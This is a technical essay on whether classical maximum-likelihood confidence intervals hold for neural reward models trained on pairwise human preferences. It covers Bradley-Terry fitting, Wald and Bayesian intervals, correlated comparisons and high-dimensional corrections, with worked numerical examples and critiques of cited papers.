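# Do classical asymptotic guarantees hold for large neural reward models?

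## Reward models and the classical guarantee

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. It is trained so that the answers people prefer score higher. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and then they train the language model to write answers that score well. The scores can also be used without training the language model further. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

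A score is an estimate from a finite number of noisy human judgements, so it has error. Statisticians usually express this error as a confidence interval, a range computed from the data by a rule that would capture the unknown quantity in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. For maximum likelihood estimates, the rule rests on an asymptotic theorem, which describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit while the model stays the same size. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) start their account of uncertainty from this theorem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. They also regard valid inference as largely an open problem once annotators differ and developers choose comparisons adaptively. A reward model can have tens of billions of weights and only a few hundred thousand comparisons to fit them with, so applying the theorem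 to it requires justification.

### How the network produces a score

A reward model starts out as a pretrained language model. Such a model turns a text into vectors, layer by layer, and its last layer converts the final vector into probabilities for the next word. To make a reward model, developers remove that last layer and put a linear head in its place, which computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, gives the construction in a few lines of code: take the vector at the last real token of the prompt and answer, pass it through one linear layer, and read off a number. With φ(x, y) for the vector that belongs to prompt x and answer y, and w for the weights of the head, the score is

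r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

Training usually adjusts w and all the weights of the network that produces φ. A variant that needs less compute holds the pretrained network fixed, treats φ as a list of given features, and fits only w. The formula for the score is the same in both cases, but fitting only w reduces the number of fitted parameters from billions to a few thousand.

### How comparisons train it

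People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a perfect one or to grade on a consistent scale, so the training data are pairs with a winner. To get from winners to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. The probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

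The log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the first answer's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human choices follow this curve. Every answer has a fixed utility. Each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias and picks whichever answer seems better. The difference between the annotator's biases for the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which gives somewhat different probabilities for the same rewards. The logistic version is popular because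 it fits data better and is mathematically convenient.

Fitting then means maximum likelihood: find the parameters θ under which the observed choices are most probable. For n comparisons the average log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ log σ( r(xᵢ, chosen answer) − r(xᵢ, rejected answer) ),

and the training loss is this quantity with its sign reversed. A pair that the network ranks wrongly has the largest effect on the next update, and a pair that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost none.

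The likelihood depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. When both answers in each pair belong to the same prompt, as is usual, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. No amount of comparison data can therefore show how good an answer is in absolute terms, only how far it is ahead of another answer to the same prompt. The spread of the logistic curve sets the unit of the scores, but developers choose the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports shifting all scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero.

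Reward scores have no fixed zero point, which can make a measure of uncertainty misleading. If several reward models agree on every reward difference but their scores are shifted by different constants, their scores for a single answer can vary widely for reasons unrelated to the data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore adds a penalty that pulls each model's scores towards zero. An interval for a reward difference avoids the problem and is the natural choice.

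Bradley-Terry models work very well for chatbot leaderboards, which have enough data to estimate a separate score for each chatbot. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, the items being compared are individual answers, and each typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward modelling can work with fewer only because the scores are not separate, since answers with similar features get similar scores. With a linear head, the difference between two rewards is w · z, where z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), and fitting the reward model becomes logistic regression on feature differences, which statisticians have understood for decades.

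### The theorem and the interval

Let θ₀ be the true parameter vector, with p entries, and let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate from n comparisons. As n grows and p stays fixed,

√n (θ̂ − θ₀) → N( 0, I(θ₀)⁻¹ ).

The error shrinks like one over the square root of n, and after multiplication by √n it follows a normal law whose variance is the inverse of the Fisher information I. The Fisher information is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood for one comparison, in other words how sharply the fit deteriorates as the parameters move away from the truth. For a linear head it is

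I(w) = E[ σ(w·z) (1 − σ(w·z)) z zᵀ ].

The factor σ(1 − σ) is the variance of a single choice. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two answers are evenly matched and falls to 0.09 when one is chosen nine times in ten. A comparison provides little information when its outcome is nearly certain or when the two answers have nearly the same features.

The proof is short enough to sketch, and the sketch shows where the conditions enter. At a maximum in the interior of the parameter space the gradient of ℓ is zero. A first-order expansion around the true value then gives

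√n (θ̂ − θ₀) ≈ [ −∇²ℓ(θ₀) ]⁻¹ · √n ∇ℓ(θ₀).

The gradient on the right is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, one per comparison. By the central limit theorem, √n times this average converges to a normal distribution, whose covariance is I if the model is correct. The curvature matrix in brackets converges to the same I by the law of large numbers. The limiting covariance of the product is therefore I⁻¹ I I⁻¹, which equals I⁻¹.

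An interval for a reward difference follows directly. Take two answers with feature difference z. Their estimated reward difference is ŵ · z, a weighted sum of approximately normal quantities, so it is approximately normal too, with variance zᵀ I⁻¹ z / n. Replace the unknown I by its estimate Î, the same average computed over the training pairs at ŵ. The 95% Wald interval is

ŵ · z ± 1.96 √( zᵀ Î⁻¹ z / n ).

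The interval is wide, as it should be, when z points in a direction along which the training pairs varied little. When the reward is not linear in its parameters, the gradient of the reward difference with respect to θ replaces z.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses intervals of this type in two ways. The first is a test of whether two answers have equal rewards, which rejects equality when the interval for the difference excludes zero. The second is a cautious best-of-N rule that keeps the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest score. This rule needs an interval for the reward of a single answer. A linear head without a constant feature can supply one, but only because the formula w · φ, not the comparisons, sets the zero point.

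### Sixty wins out of a hundred

The smallest case has one prompt, two answers and one unknown: the reward difference d. Suppose that 100 people judge the pair independently and that 60 prefer the first answer. The maximum likelihood estimate is the observed log-odds,

log(60/40) = 0.405.

Each comparison contributes information 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so 100 comparisons contribute 24, and the standard error is 1/√24 = 0.204. The 95% interval is 0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.204, or 0.005 to 0.806, which corresponds to winning probabilities of 50.1% to 69.1%. The interval just excludes zero, so the first answer's advantage is statistically significant at the 5% level.

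The 95% refers to coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true d. The true d is fixed, while the interval varies from sample to sample. If the first answer wins 60% of the time, the true d is 0.405. In repeated samples of 100 new people, the interval contains this value exactly when the first answer wins between 51 and 69 times, which has a binomial probability of about 94.8%. This is close to the stated 95%, so the asymptotic approximation is already excellent at n = 100. Coverage is a property of the procedure; the particular interval from 0.005 to 0.806 either contains the true d or does not. The interval also does not predict the next person's vote, which requires a prediction interval.

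The example has one parameter and 100 observations. Real reward models are nowhere near that ratio.

### How large the models and datasets are

Reward models range from about 350 million weights to 70 billion, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). The feature vector grows far more slowly than the network. In Meta's open Llama models, it has 2,048 entries at 1 billion weights and 3,072 at 3 billion, according to the configurations in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 4,096 entries at 8 billion weights and 8,192 at 70 billion.

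The experiments in *RewardUQ* use three public preference sets of typical size: UltraFeedback with about 62,000 training pairs, a Skywork set with about 77,000, and the Tulu 3 set with about 273,000. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled a much larger set of 40 million pairs and kept 26 million after curation. They trained eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights on those 26 million, using only the Bradley-Terry loss.

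The table sets the features against the smallest of these datasets and the weights against the largest.

| Network size (weights) | Entries in the feature vector | Comparisons per feature, with 62,000 pairs | Weights per comparison, with 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 30 | 38 |
| 3 billion | 3,072 | 20 | 115 |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 15 | 308 |
| 70 billion | 8,192 | 8 | 2,692 |

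A linear head on fixed features always has fewer parameters than comparisons, though sometimes only by a factor of eight. A network whose parameters are all trained is overparameterized even with the largest dataset, meaning it has more trainable parameters than comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model has about 129,000 parameters per comparison.

### What the theorem assumes

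The proof requires six conditions. Liu, Lu and Sun state several of them for reward models: a fixed dimension, a true reward that is linear in known features, independent and identically distributed comparisons, and feature differences that vary in every direction. A large reward model departs from all six in some way.

- The number of parameters p stays fixed while n grows. With a linear head p is a noticeable fraction of n, and with a fully trained network p is larger than n.

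- The model is correct, so that some parameter value reproduces the true choice probabilities. Real annotators differ in values and attention (InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time), and one logistic curve around one shared reward is unlikely to describe them all; the estimate then heads for a pseudo-true parameter, the best approximation that the model allows.

- The likelihood has a unique maximum in the interior of the parameter space. A network flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly can keep raising the likelihood by stretching its scores, in which case no maximum exists.

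- The Fisher information is invertible. Each comparison adds a matrix of rank one to the estimate Î, so 26 million comparisons cannot fill out a matrix with 8 billion rows, and its inverse does not exist.

- The comparisons are independent. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes as "very correlated", while Liu, Zeng and colleagues deliberately searched for new pairs resembling those that their current model got wrong.

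- The optimiser reaches the maximum. According to Lambert, developers most commonly stop after a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, and Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training a network finds the global optimum.

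## The view that the guarantee holds for a linear head on frozen features

The simplest defence of the classical theorem applies it only to the linear head w. If a developer freezes the pretrained network and fits only w, the frozen weights determine the features recorded for each answer, and they stay the same when new annotators judge new pairs. Only the estimate ŵ changes from sample to sample, so only ŵ needs a standard error.

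### Why the features can count as fixed

If the network's training ended before anyone collected the comparisons, φ is the same function in every repeated sample. The feature differences z₁, …, zₙ are then ordinary covariates in a logistic regression, like age or dose in a medical trial, and the theorem applies conditionally on them.

Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that statisticians can apply existing tools for generalised linear models to this setting. The older theory of ranking a fixed set of items uses the same approach. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), asymptotic normality and a consistent variance estimate together give confidence intervals for low-dimensional parameters.

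Freezing the network also makes most of the theorem's six conditions hold. The number of parameters p stays fixed as data accumulate. The log-likelihood is concave, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum. The Fisher information is normally invertible, because 62,000 comparisons are easily enough to give a matrix with 4,096 rows full rank. A finite maximum exists unless some w ranks every training pair correctly, which is unlikely with 15 noisy comparisons per feature. Freezing does not ensure the other two conditions, which are that the true reward is linear in φ and that the comparisons are independent.

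The conditional argument fails if a developer trains the whole network on the comparisons and then applies the formula for the head to the same comparisons, because the features then depend on the annotators' choices. The argument holds again if the developer splits the data, trains the network on one part, freezes it, and fits the head on the other part, although each step then has a smaller sample.

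### A bound for finite samples

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse exactly this set-up. In a footnote they acknowledge that InstructGPT's developers could train the features as well, and say that they fix them to simplify the theory. Their main lemma needs no limit. Suppose that no feature vector is longer than L, that w is no longer than B, and that the training pairs vary in every direction. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

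√( (1/n) Σ ((ŵ − w)·zᵢ)² ) ≤ (C/γ) √( (p + log(1/δ)) / n ), where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)).

The left side is the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences over the training pairs. On the right, γ is the variance of a choice between two answers whose rewards differ by LB, and C is an unspecified constant. The size of the frozen network does not appear on either side.

The bound holds but is very loose. With 2,048 features, 62,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05 and LB = 5, so that rewards lie between −5 and 5, 1/γ is about 150 and the bound is 27 times C. Reward differences lie between −10 and 10, so the error can't exceed 20 even without the bound. With C = 1, getting the bound below 1 would take about 46 million comparisons. The classical approximation is much sharper because it uses the information in the data instead of the worst case. For evenly matched pairs, it puts the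 same error at 2√(p/n), or 0.36. The lemma shows how the error shrinks, but a developer who wants a usable interval still needs the asymptotic theorem.

Zhu and colleagues use their bound to justify caution. They construct a problem with four possible answers in which choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every sample size n above one. If a rule instead scores each choice by its lowest plausible reward, its loss shrinks like 1/√n.

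### Several comparisons from one ranking

When developers split one annotator's ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, the pairs are dependent. In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues show that the resulting estimate is still asymptotically normal, but its covariance is the sandwich A⁻¹MA⁻¹ instead of the inverse Fisher information. Here A is the curvature of the log-likelihood, and M is the covariance of the gradient summed over all pairs from one prompt. M includes the products of gradients from different pairs in the same ranking, which the inverse Fisher information leaves out.

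The size of the correction is easy to calculate when all K answers are equally good, so that every ranking is equally likely. The number of rivals that a given answer beats is then uniform on 0, 1, …, K − 1, with variance (K² − 1)/12. If the K − 1 comparisons were independent coin tosses, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The true variance is therefore (K + 1)/3 times the value given by the simple formula, and the variance of ŵ is larger by the same factor. With four answers per prompt, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 87% of the time. With nine, the upper end of InstructGPT's range, it does so 72% of the time. The guarantee still holds if the statistician treats the prompt as the unit of observation.

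### Choosing which pairs to compare

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, start from a practical question: which pairs should a developer send to annotators? Their answer rests on a limit theorem. If some parameter value θ* reproduces the true reward, then √n(θ̂ − θ*) converges to a normal distribution whose covariance is at most a constant times the inverse of

Σ = E[ σ(Δ) (1 − σ(Δ)) g gᵀ ].

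Here Δ is the true reward difference between the two answers, and g is the difference between their reward gradients. The full version also allows for weights on the prompts. For a linear head, g equals z and Σ is the Fisher information of the classical theorem. The result holds for any distribution from which the developer draws the pairs, as long as the draws are independent, so choosing that distribution deliberately does not invalidate the intervals. The result does not cover picking new pairs in response to earlier labels, because the draws are then no longer independent.

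Feng and colleagues use the formula to design a sampling rule that favours informative pairs. Half the time, both answers come from the current language model. Otherwise, one comes from a version that exaggerates the model's learned preferences and one from a version that weakens them. They tested the rule on Llama 3.1 8B, using a reward model in place of annotators. In one of two settings, it reached the final reward of competing rules with about 40% less training. This result supports the idea behind the formula but does not test the normal approximation, because they measured reward and distance from the original model, not the spread of θ̂.

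A second theorem in *PILAF* shows that the loss from using θ̂ in place of θ* is of order p/n, where p is the number of trained parameters and n is the number of comparisons. The theorem's only restriction on p is that it is fixed. For a linear head with 4,096 parameters and 62,000 comparisons, the ratio is 0.07, which is small enough for the result to be informative. When the whole network is trained, the ratio is far above 1.

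### Annotators who differ in reliability

Liu, Lu and Sun developed the most complete version of this view. They keep the linear reward on known features but drop the assumption that all annotators are equally careful. Let v describe an annotator: age, education, familiarity with language models and so on. The probability of preferring the first answer becomes

σ( k(v) · (w·z) ), with k(v) = ψ₀(v) + γ·ψ(v).

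The factor k(v) is the annotator's "rationality". An annotator with a large positive k(v) nearly always picks the better answer, one with k(v) = 0 guesses, and one with a negative k(v) tends to pick the worse answer. The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known. The coefficient of ψ₀ is fixed at 1 because otherwise doubling w and halving k would fit the data equally well. Here γ is a vector of coefficients, unrelated to the constant γ in the finite-sample bound. Both w and γ have fixed dimension.

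The product of two unknowns costs the problem its concavity. With γ held fixed the best w is easy to find, and the reverse is also true, but the joint problem may have several local optima. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore alternate: one gradient step for w, then one for γ at the new w, repeated T times. They prove that the squared error after T rounds is at most

ρᵀ b² + c log(1/δ) / ((1 − ρ) n), for some ρ between 0 and 1,

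where the exponent T is the number of rounds and b bounds the distance between the starting point and the truth. The first term is the optimiser's remaining error, which falls geometrically. The second is sampling error, which more computing cannot remove. The proof requires a start sufficiently close to the truth, small steps, and only weak interaction between the annotators' characteristics and the answers' features.

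If T grows fast enough relative to log n, the optimiser's error becomes negligible and the estimates have the same normal limit as the maximum likelihood estimate. This improves on the textbook theorem, which describes an exact maximum, because it applies to the output of an algorithm that someone can run.

To get an interval for a reward, one has to allow for not knowing γ. Write the Fisher information in blocks, with I_ww for the head, I_γγ for the rationality coefficients and I_wγ for the interaction. The information left for w is

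J = I_ww − I_wγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γw.

Subtracting the second term can only reduce the information, so uncertainty about the annotators widens the interval or leaves it unchanged. The plug-in estimate Ĵ replaces each expectation by an average over the training pairs at the fitted values. The 95% interval for one answer with features φ is

ŵ·φ ± 1.96 √( φᵀ Ĵ⁻¹ φ / n ).

### The simulated coverage

Liu, Lu and Sun checked the intervals on artificial data, where the true values are known. Each prompt was a single random number, s, and each answer was another, a. The reward had three features (s²a, a²s and as), and rationality had two coefficients. They repeated the experiment 2,000 times for each sample size and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

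| Interval for | n = 200 | n = 400 | n = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, on average | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| Reward at s = 1/2, a = 1/4 | 94.3% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Reward at s = 1/2, a = 1/2 | 91.7% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Reward at s = 1, a = 1/4 | 93.2% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Reward at s = 1, a = 1/2 | 91.7% | 92.3% | 95.3% |

These results are good for a nonconvex problem, though not perfect. With 2,000 repetitions, chance would typically move the measured coverage only about half a percentage point from a true value of 95%, so the 92% at n = 400 is a real shortfall. It is gone at n = 600. The test conditions were also favorable. There were 200 to 600 comparisons for five unknown parameters, or 40 to 120 per parameter, and the simulated rewards followed the assumed model exactly.

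### The intervals on real data

For a real application, Liu, Lu and Sun used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from various language models. They built 42,306 pairs from the scores, counting the higher-scored answer as the winner. The features came from OPT-1.3B, an open model whose vector has 2,048 entries. Setting aside a fifth of the pairs left about 33,800 for about 2,080 parameters, or 16 comparisons per parameter. That ratio is well below the range they had simulated, and far enough from the classical limit that some statisticians would correct the formulas for p/n.

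Nobody can check coverage here because the true rewards are unknown. The theorem's conditions can be checked, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that the application meets them. First, the theory assumes independent pairs, but PRISM participants scored several answers to the same prompt, so the pairs are correlated, as pairs from one ranking are. Second, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data were chosen by performance on the held-out pairs, which is a sensible way to predict well but does not ensure convergence. The chosen settings were 20 passes in batches of 32 with a learning rate of 0.00005, which gives about 21,000 steps. If these were plain gradient steps, as in the paper's algorithm, their step sizes add up to just over 1. In a direction where the log-likelihood has curvature c, the starting error is then multiplied by about e⁻ᶜ, so most of it would remain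 in directions with little curvature, where the data are least informative.

The published rationality coefficient for men is 0.053, with an interval from 0.050 to 0.057. Each comparison contributes at most a quarter of its squared reward difference to the information about this coefficient, so for an interval this narrow, the fitted rewards within training pairs would have to differ by more than 5 in root mean square. In the paper's two worked examples, they differ by 0.02 and 1.55. These examples come from other prompts, so either the differences in the training pairs are much larger or the interval is too narrow.

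The worked examples compare answers from two models, Zephyr and Dolly. For a film review, the estimated rewards are 0.494 and 0.472 and the interval for the difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183, a tie. For a cocktail recipe, the rewards are 1.445 and −0.101 and the interval runs from 0.384 to 2.708, a win for Zephyr. Over 805 prompts, with ties counted as half, Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%, which means that it won just six more comparisons than it lost. (The authors present this as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on the models.)

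### The variance of a difference

In these comparisons, Liu, Lu and Sun wrongly compute the variance of a reward difference by adding the variances of the two rewards. They justify this by noting that the answers come from two different language models and are independent given the prompt. But the randomness in the interval comes from ŵ, which both rewards use. The features φ₁ and φ₂ are known vectors once the two answers are given.

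Write V for the estimated covariance matrix of ŵ, here Ĵ⁻¹/n. Then

Var( ŵ·φ₁ − ŵ·φ₂ ) = (φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ V (φ₁ − φ₂) = φ₁ᵀVφ₁ + φ₂ᵀVφ₂ − 2 φ₁ᵀVφ₂.

The paper's formula omits the last term. If the errors in the two rewards are positively correlated, the correct variance is smaller than the formula gives, so the published interval is too wide. The interval is too narrow if the errors are negatively correlated.

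To see which is likelier, let m be the midpoint of the two feature vectors and z their difference. The correct variance is zᵀVz. The sum of the two separate variances works out as

2 mᵀVm + ½ zᵀVz.

This is too large whenever mᵀVm exceeds a quarter of zᵀVz, that is, when the standard error of the two answers' average reward is more than half the standard error of their difference in reward. This should usually hold, because comparisons determine differences in reward much more precisely than average rewards.

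Adding the variances of two separate rewards can understate the variance of their difference by at most half, which would lower coverage from 95% to about 83%, but it can overstate that variance by any amount. An example that Zhu and colleagues give for another purpose shows why. Two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparisons between them give information about the weight on the second feature but none about the first. Each separate reward therefore has unbounded variance, while the variance of the difference is finite because the first feature cancels.

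Something similar may have happened with PRISM. The two printed intervals, one for a film review and one for a cocktail recipe, have almost identical half-widths of 1.160 and 1.162. A large component common to all the feature vectors would explain this, and it would cancel in the correct formula. If the errors in the two rewards had equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, for example, the half-width would fall from 1.16 to 0.37, and many ties would become wins or losses. For answers that are not independent, the paper gives an upper bound on the variance, which is always safe but makes the intervals even wider. The exact formula uses the same matrix, so it needs no further computation. The coverage simulation could not have revealed the problem, because it tested only intervals for parameters and single rewards.

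*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a paper on matching users with language models, includes the missing term by subtracting twice the covariance when it computes the probability that a user prefers one model to another.

### The Bayesian route to the same formula

A Bayesian analysis gives nearly the same interval. If the entries of w have independent normal priors with mean zero and variance 1/λ, the most probable w given the data maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty on large weights. The full posterior has no simple form, so one uses the Laplace approximation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes this method, which expands the loss to second order around its minimum and treats the result as a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix.

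*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this matrix for a Bradley-Terry head:

H = Σ σ(ŵ·zᵢ) (1 − σ(ŵ·zᵢ)) zᵢzᵢᵀ + λI = nÎ + λI.

The 95% interval for a reward difference is therefore

ŵ·z ± 1.96 √( zᵀ (nÎ + λI)⁻¹ z ).

With λ = 0 this is the Wald interval. With λ above zero, the two agree closely in any direction where the comparisons carry much more information than the prior. They part in directions where the training pairs hardly varied. The Wald interval grows without limit there, while the Bayesian one stops at a half-width of 1.96|z|/√λ, a number that comes entirely from the prior. Because the calculation starts from the joint distribution of w, it includes the covariance between the two rewards automatically. (Implementations differ: *RewardUQ* drops the factors σ(1 − σ) to save computation, which at least halves the standard deviation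 wherever the data dominate, and then rescales it.)

The agreement between the classical and Bayesian intervals suggests that the algebra is right, but it is not independent evidence of coverage. Both intervals use the same likelihood, curvature and features, so an error in any of these makes both unreliable. The Bayesian interval's 95% is also the probability that the reward lies in the interval, given the data and the prior, rather than a coverage rate.

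### Error that the interval leaves out

Even if every condition holds, the interval measures only the error in the head. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a formula that splits the squared sensitivity of an answer's relative score to all the parameters into two terms. The relative score is the answer's score relative to the average for the same prompt. The first term depends on the features and describes the effect of changing w, and the second describes the effect of changing the weights that produce the features. The interval for the head includes only the first term, so it is correct only if the network is frozen.

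The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that φ describes the answers poorly. Suppose that annotators prefer answers with genuine citations, but the frozen features don't encode whether a citation is genuine. Then no choice of w can reproduce the annotators' preferences. More comparisons narrow the interval around the best approximation these features allow, which can be far from the difference that annotators care about. A second frozen network would give the same two answers different features, and therefore a different best approximation with its own narrow interval. The two intervals need not overlap, and neither standard error includes the gap between them.

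## The view that the formulas must be corrected for the number of features

The classical interval for a linear head comes from a limit in which the number of features p stays fixed while the number of comparisons n grows. A real head has one p and one n, so any limit only approximates it, and a different limit may come closer. Statisticians who hold this view keep the frozen features, the linear reward and the logistic choice probabilities, but let p and n grow together at a fixed aspect ratio κ = p/n. The formulas in this proportional regime depend on κ and reduce to the classical ones as κ goes to zero.

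### How fast the number of features may grow

Earlier theorists kept the classical formulas and asked how fast p could grow before they failed. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, recount the standard answers, which go back to Stephen Portnoy. The normal approximation for ŵ holds if p²/n goes to zero. The likelihood-ratio test compares the best log-likelihood with and without some parameter, such as the weight on a feature that tracks answer length. Under classical theory, twice the difference follows a chi-square distribution if the true weight is zero. This approximation holds under the weaker condition that p^(3/2)/n goes to zero.

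Both conditions describe sequences of problems, and neither gives a threshold below which a particular head is safe. Practitioners have relied on rules of thumb instead, such as five or ten observations per feature. Sur and Candès show that these rules fail when there are many features.

### An experiment with 800 features

They simulated logistic regressions with n = 4,000 observations and p = 800 independent normal features, or five observations per feature. They scaled the true coefficients so that the log-odds had variance γ² = 5, where γ is the signal strength. For a reward head, γ is the standard deviation of the true reward differences over the training pairs.

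A signal of this size is realistic for human preferences. If reward differences are normally distributed with variance 5, two annotators who judge the same pair agree about 72% of the time, close to the 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers.

Classical theory predicts that the estimates will center on the true coefficients. In the simulation, they centered on 1.499 times the true coefficients, so the estimated effects were about 50% too large. The estimates also varied more than the theory predicts. For coefficients whose true value was zero, the standard deviation over 10,000 repetitions was about 4.75, compared with 2.66 from the inverse Fisher information. Likelihood-ratio tests at the 5% level rejected 10.77% of true null hypotheses. At the 0.01% level, they rejected 0.136%, nearly fourteen times the nominal rate.

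The gap between 4.75 and 2.66 overstates the error in intervals computed in practice. The true coefficients are unknown, so software evaluates the information at the inflated estimates, which make choices look more predictable and each comparison less informative. The resulting standard errors are larger than 2.66, though they stayed below 4.5 in the simulation. The rejection rate of 10.77% implies that the true standard deviation was about 1.22 times the typical reported standard error. A nominal 95% interval for a coefficient that is really zero would therefore include zero about 89% of the time.

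### Overconfident preference probabilities

The inflation comes from overfitting. With many features, the fitted model can happen to score the chosen option higher even in some noisy comparisons, and stretching all the scores then increases the likelihood. A reward difference of 1, which should mean a 73% chance of winning, is estimated as about 1.5, which means an 82% chance. A difference of 2 is estimated as about 3, which raises the predicted chance from 88% to 95%.

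Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *SLOE*, repeated the experiment at the same n and p. The fitted model's probabilities were overconfident, but its accuracy on new cases was respectable, at 70% compared with 77% for the best possible rule. A developer who looks only at accuracy would not notice the overconfidence.

Multiplying every reward difference by the same factor doesn't change which answer scores highest, so inflation alone doesn't affect ordinary best-of-N sampling. It does affect the cautious version, which uses lower confidence bounds. Inflated scores and understated standard errors both raise those bounds, making the rule less cautious than its stated confidence level implies.

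### Three equations for the correction

Sur and Candès derive the inflation from a system of three equations in three unknowns. The unknown α is the inflation factor, s is the standard deviation of a coefficient, and λ measures how far a single comparison can pull its own fitted value. Take a comparison that the first answer lost. Let Q₁ be minus the true reward difference, and let Q₂ be the difference that a model fitted without this comparison would predict:

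Q₁ = γZ₁ and Q₂ = −αQ₁ + √κ s Z₂, with Z₁ and Z₂ independent standard normal.

Including the comparison pulls the prediction towards the observed outcome. The new fitted value T solves

T + λσ(T) = Q₂.

Here σ is still the logistic function, so σ(T) is the fitted probability of the outcome that did not happen, in other words the residual. The three equations are

s² = (λ²/κ²) E[ 2σ(Q₁) σ(T)² ],

0 = E[ σ(Q₁) Q₁ σ(T) ],

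1 − κ = E[ 2σ(Q₁) / (1 + λσ(T)(1 − σ(T))) ].

The factor 2σ(Q₁) appears throughout because the first answer is more likely to lose when its true reward is lower. In the first equation, the spread of the estimates comes from the size of the residuals. The second makes the residuals uncorrelated with the true reward differences, as they must be at a maximum, where the gradient is zero. The third counts degrees of freedom. The fraction inside it is the rate at which a fitted value changes with the prediction made without that data point, and this rate averages 1 − κ because p parameters use up p of the n degrees of freedom.

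At κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, the solution has α = 1.499 and s = 4.744, which agrees with the simulation. At κ = 0.1, it has α = 1.1678, s = 3.3466 and λ = 0.9605. In repeated fits with 800 features and 8,000 observations, Sur and Candès measured an inflation of 1.1681 and a standard deviation of 3.3489.

The 800 unknown coefficients enter these equations only through γ, because rotating independent standard normal features does not change their distribution. One can therefore rotate the axes until the vector of true coefficients lies along the first axis, so that only its length matters. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) extends the argument to correlated features. If the features have covariance Σ = LLᵀ, then Lᵀŵ is exactly the maximum likelihood estimate for a problem with uncorrelated features and true coefficients Lᵀw.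 The same three equations apply, with γ² = wᵀΣw.

### The rescaled likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio test needs its own correction. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur, Chen and Candès, 2017) proves that when there is no signal, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution scaled by a constant greater than one. At κ = 0.3 the constant is about 1.5, so an uncorrected 5% test would reject about 11% of true nulls. The paper also tries the Bartlett correction, the usual remedy for small samples, on 480,000 p-values from simulations with 1,200 features and 4,000 observations. The p-values remained far from uniform, but dividing the statistic by the new constant made them uniform.

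Sur and Candès show in the later paper that the constant becomes κs²/λ when there is a signal. This constant is also the ratio of a coefficient's true variance to the variance that software reports. At κ = 0.1 and γ² = 5 it is 1.166, so reported standard errors are about 7% too small.

### When no maximum exists

A corrected interval requires a finite estimate, which doesn't exist if some w ranks every training pair correctly. With enough features, such a w turns up by chance. If annotators choose at random, a counting argument by Thomas Cover gives the probability that some w fits all n choices. It equals the probability of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For large n, this probability jumps from almost zero to almost one as p/n passes one half.

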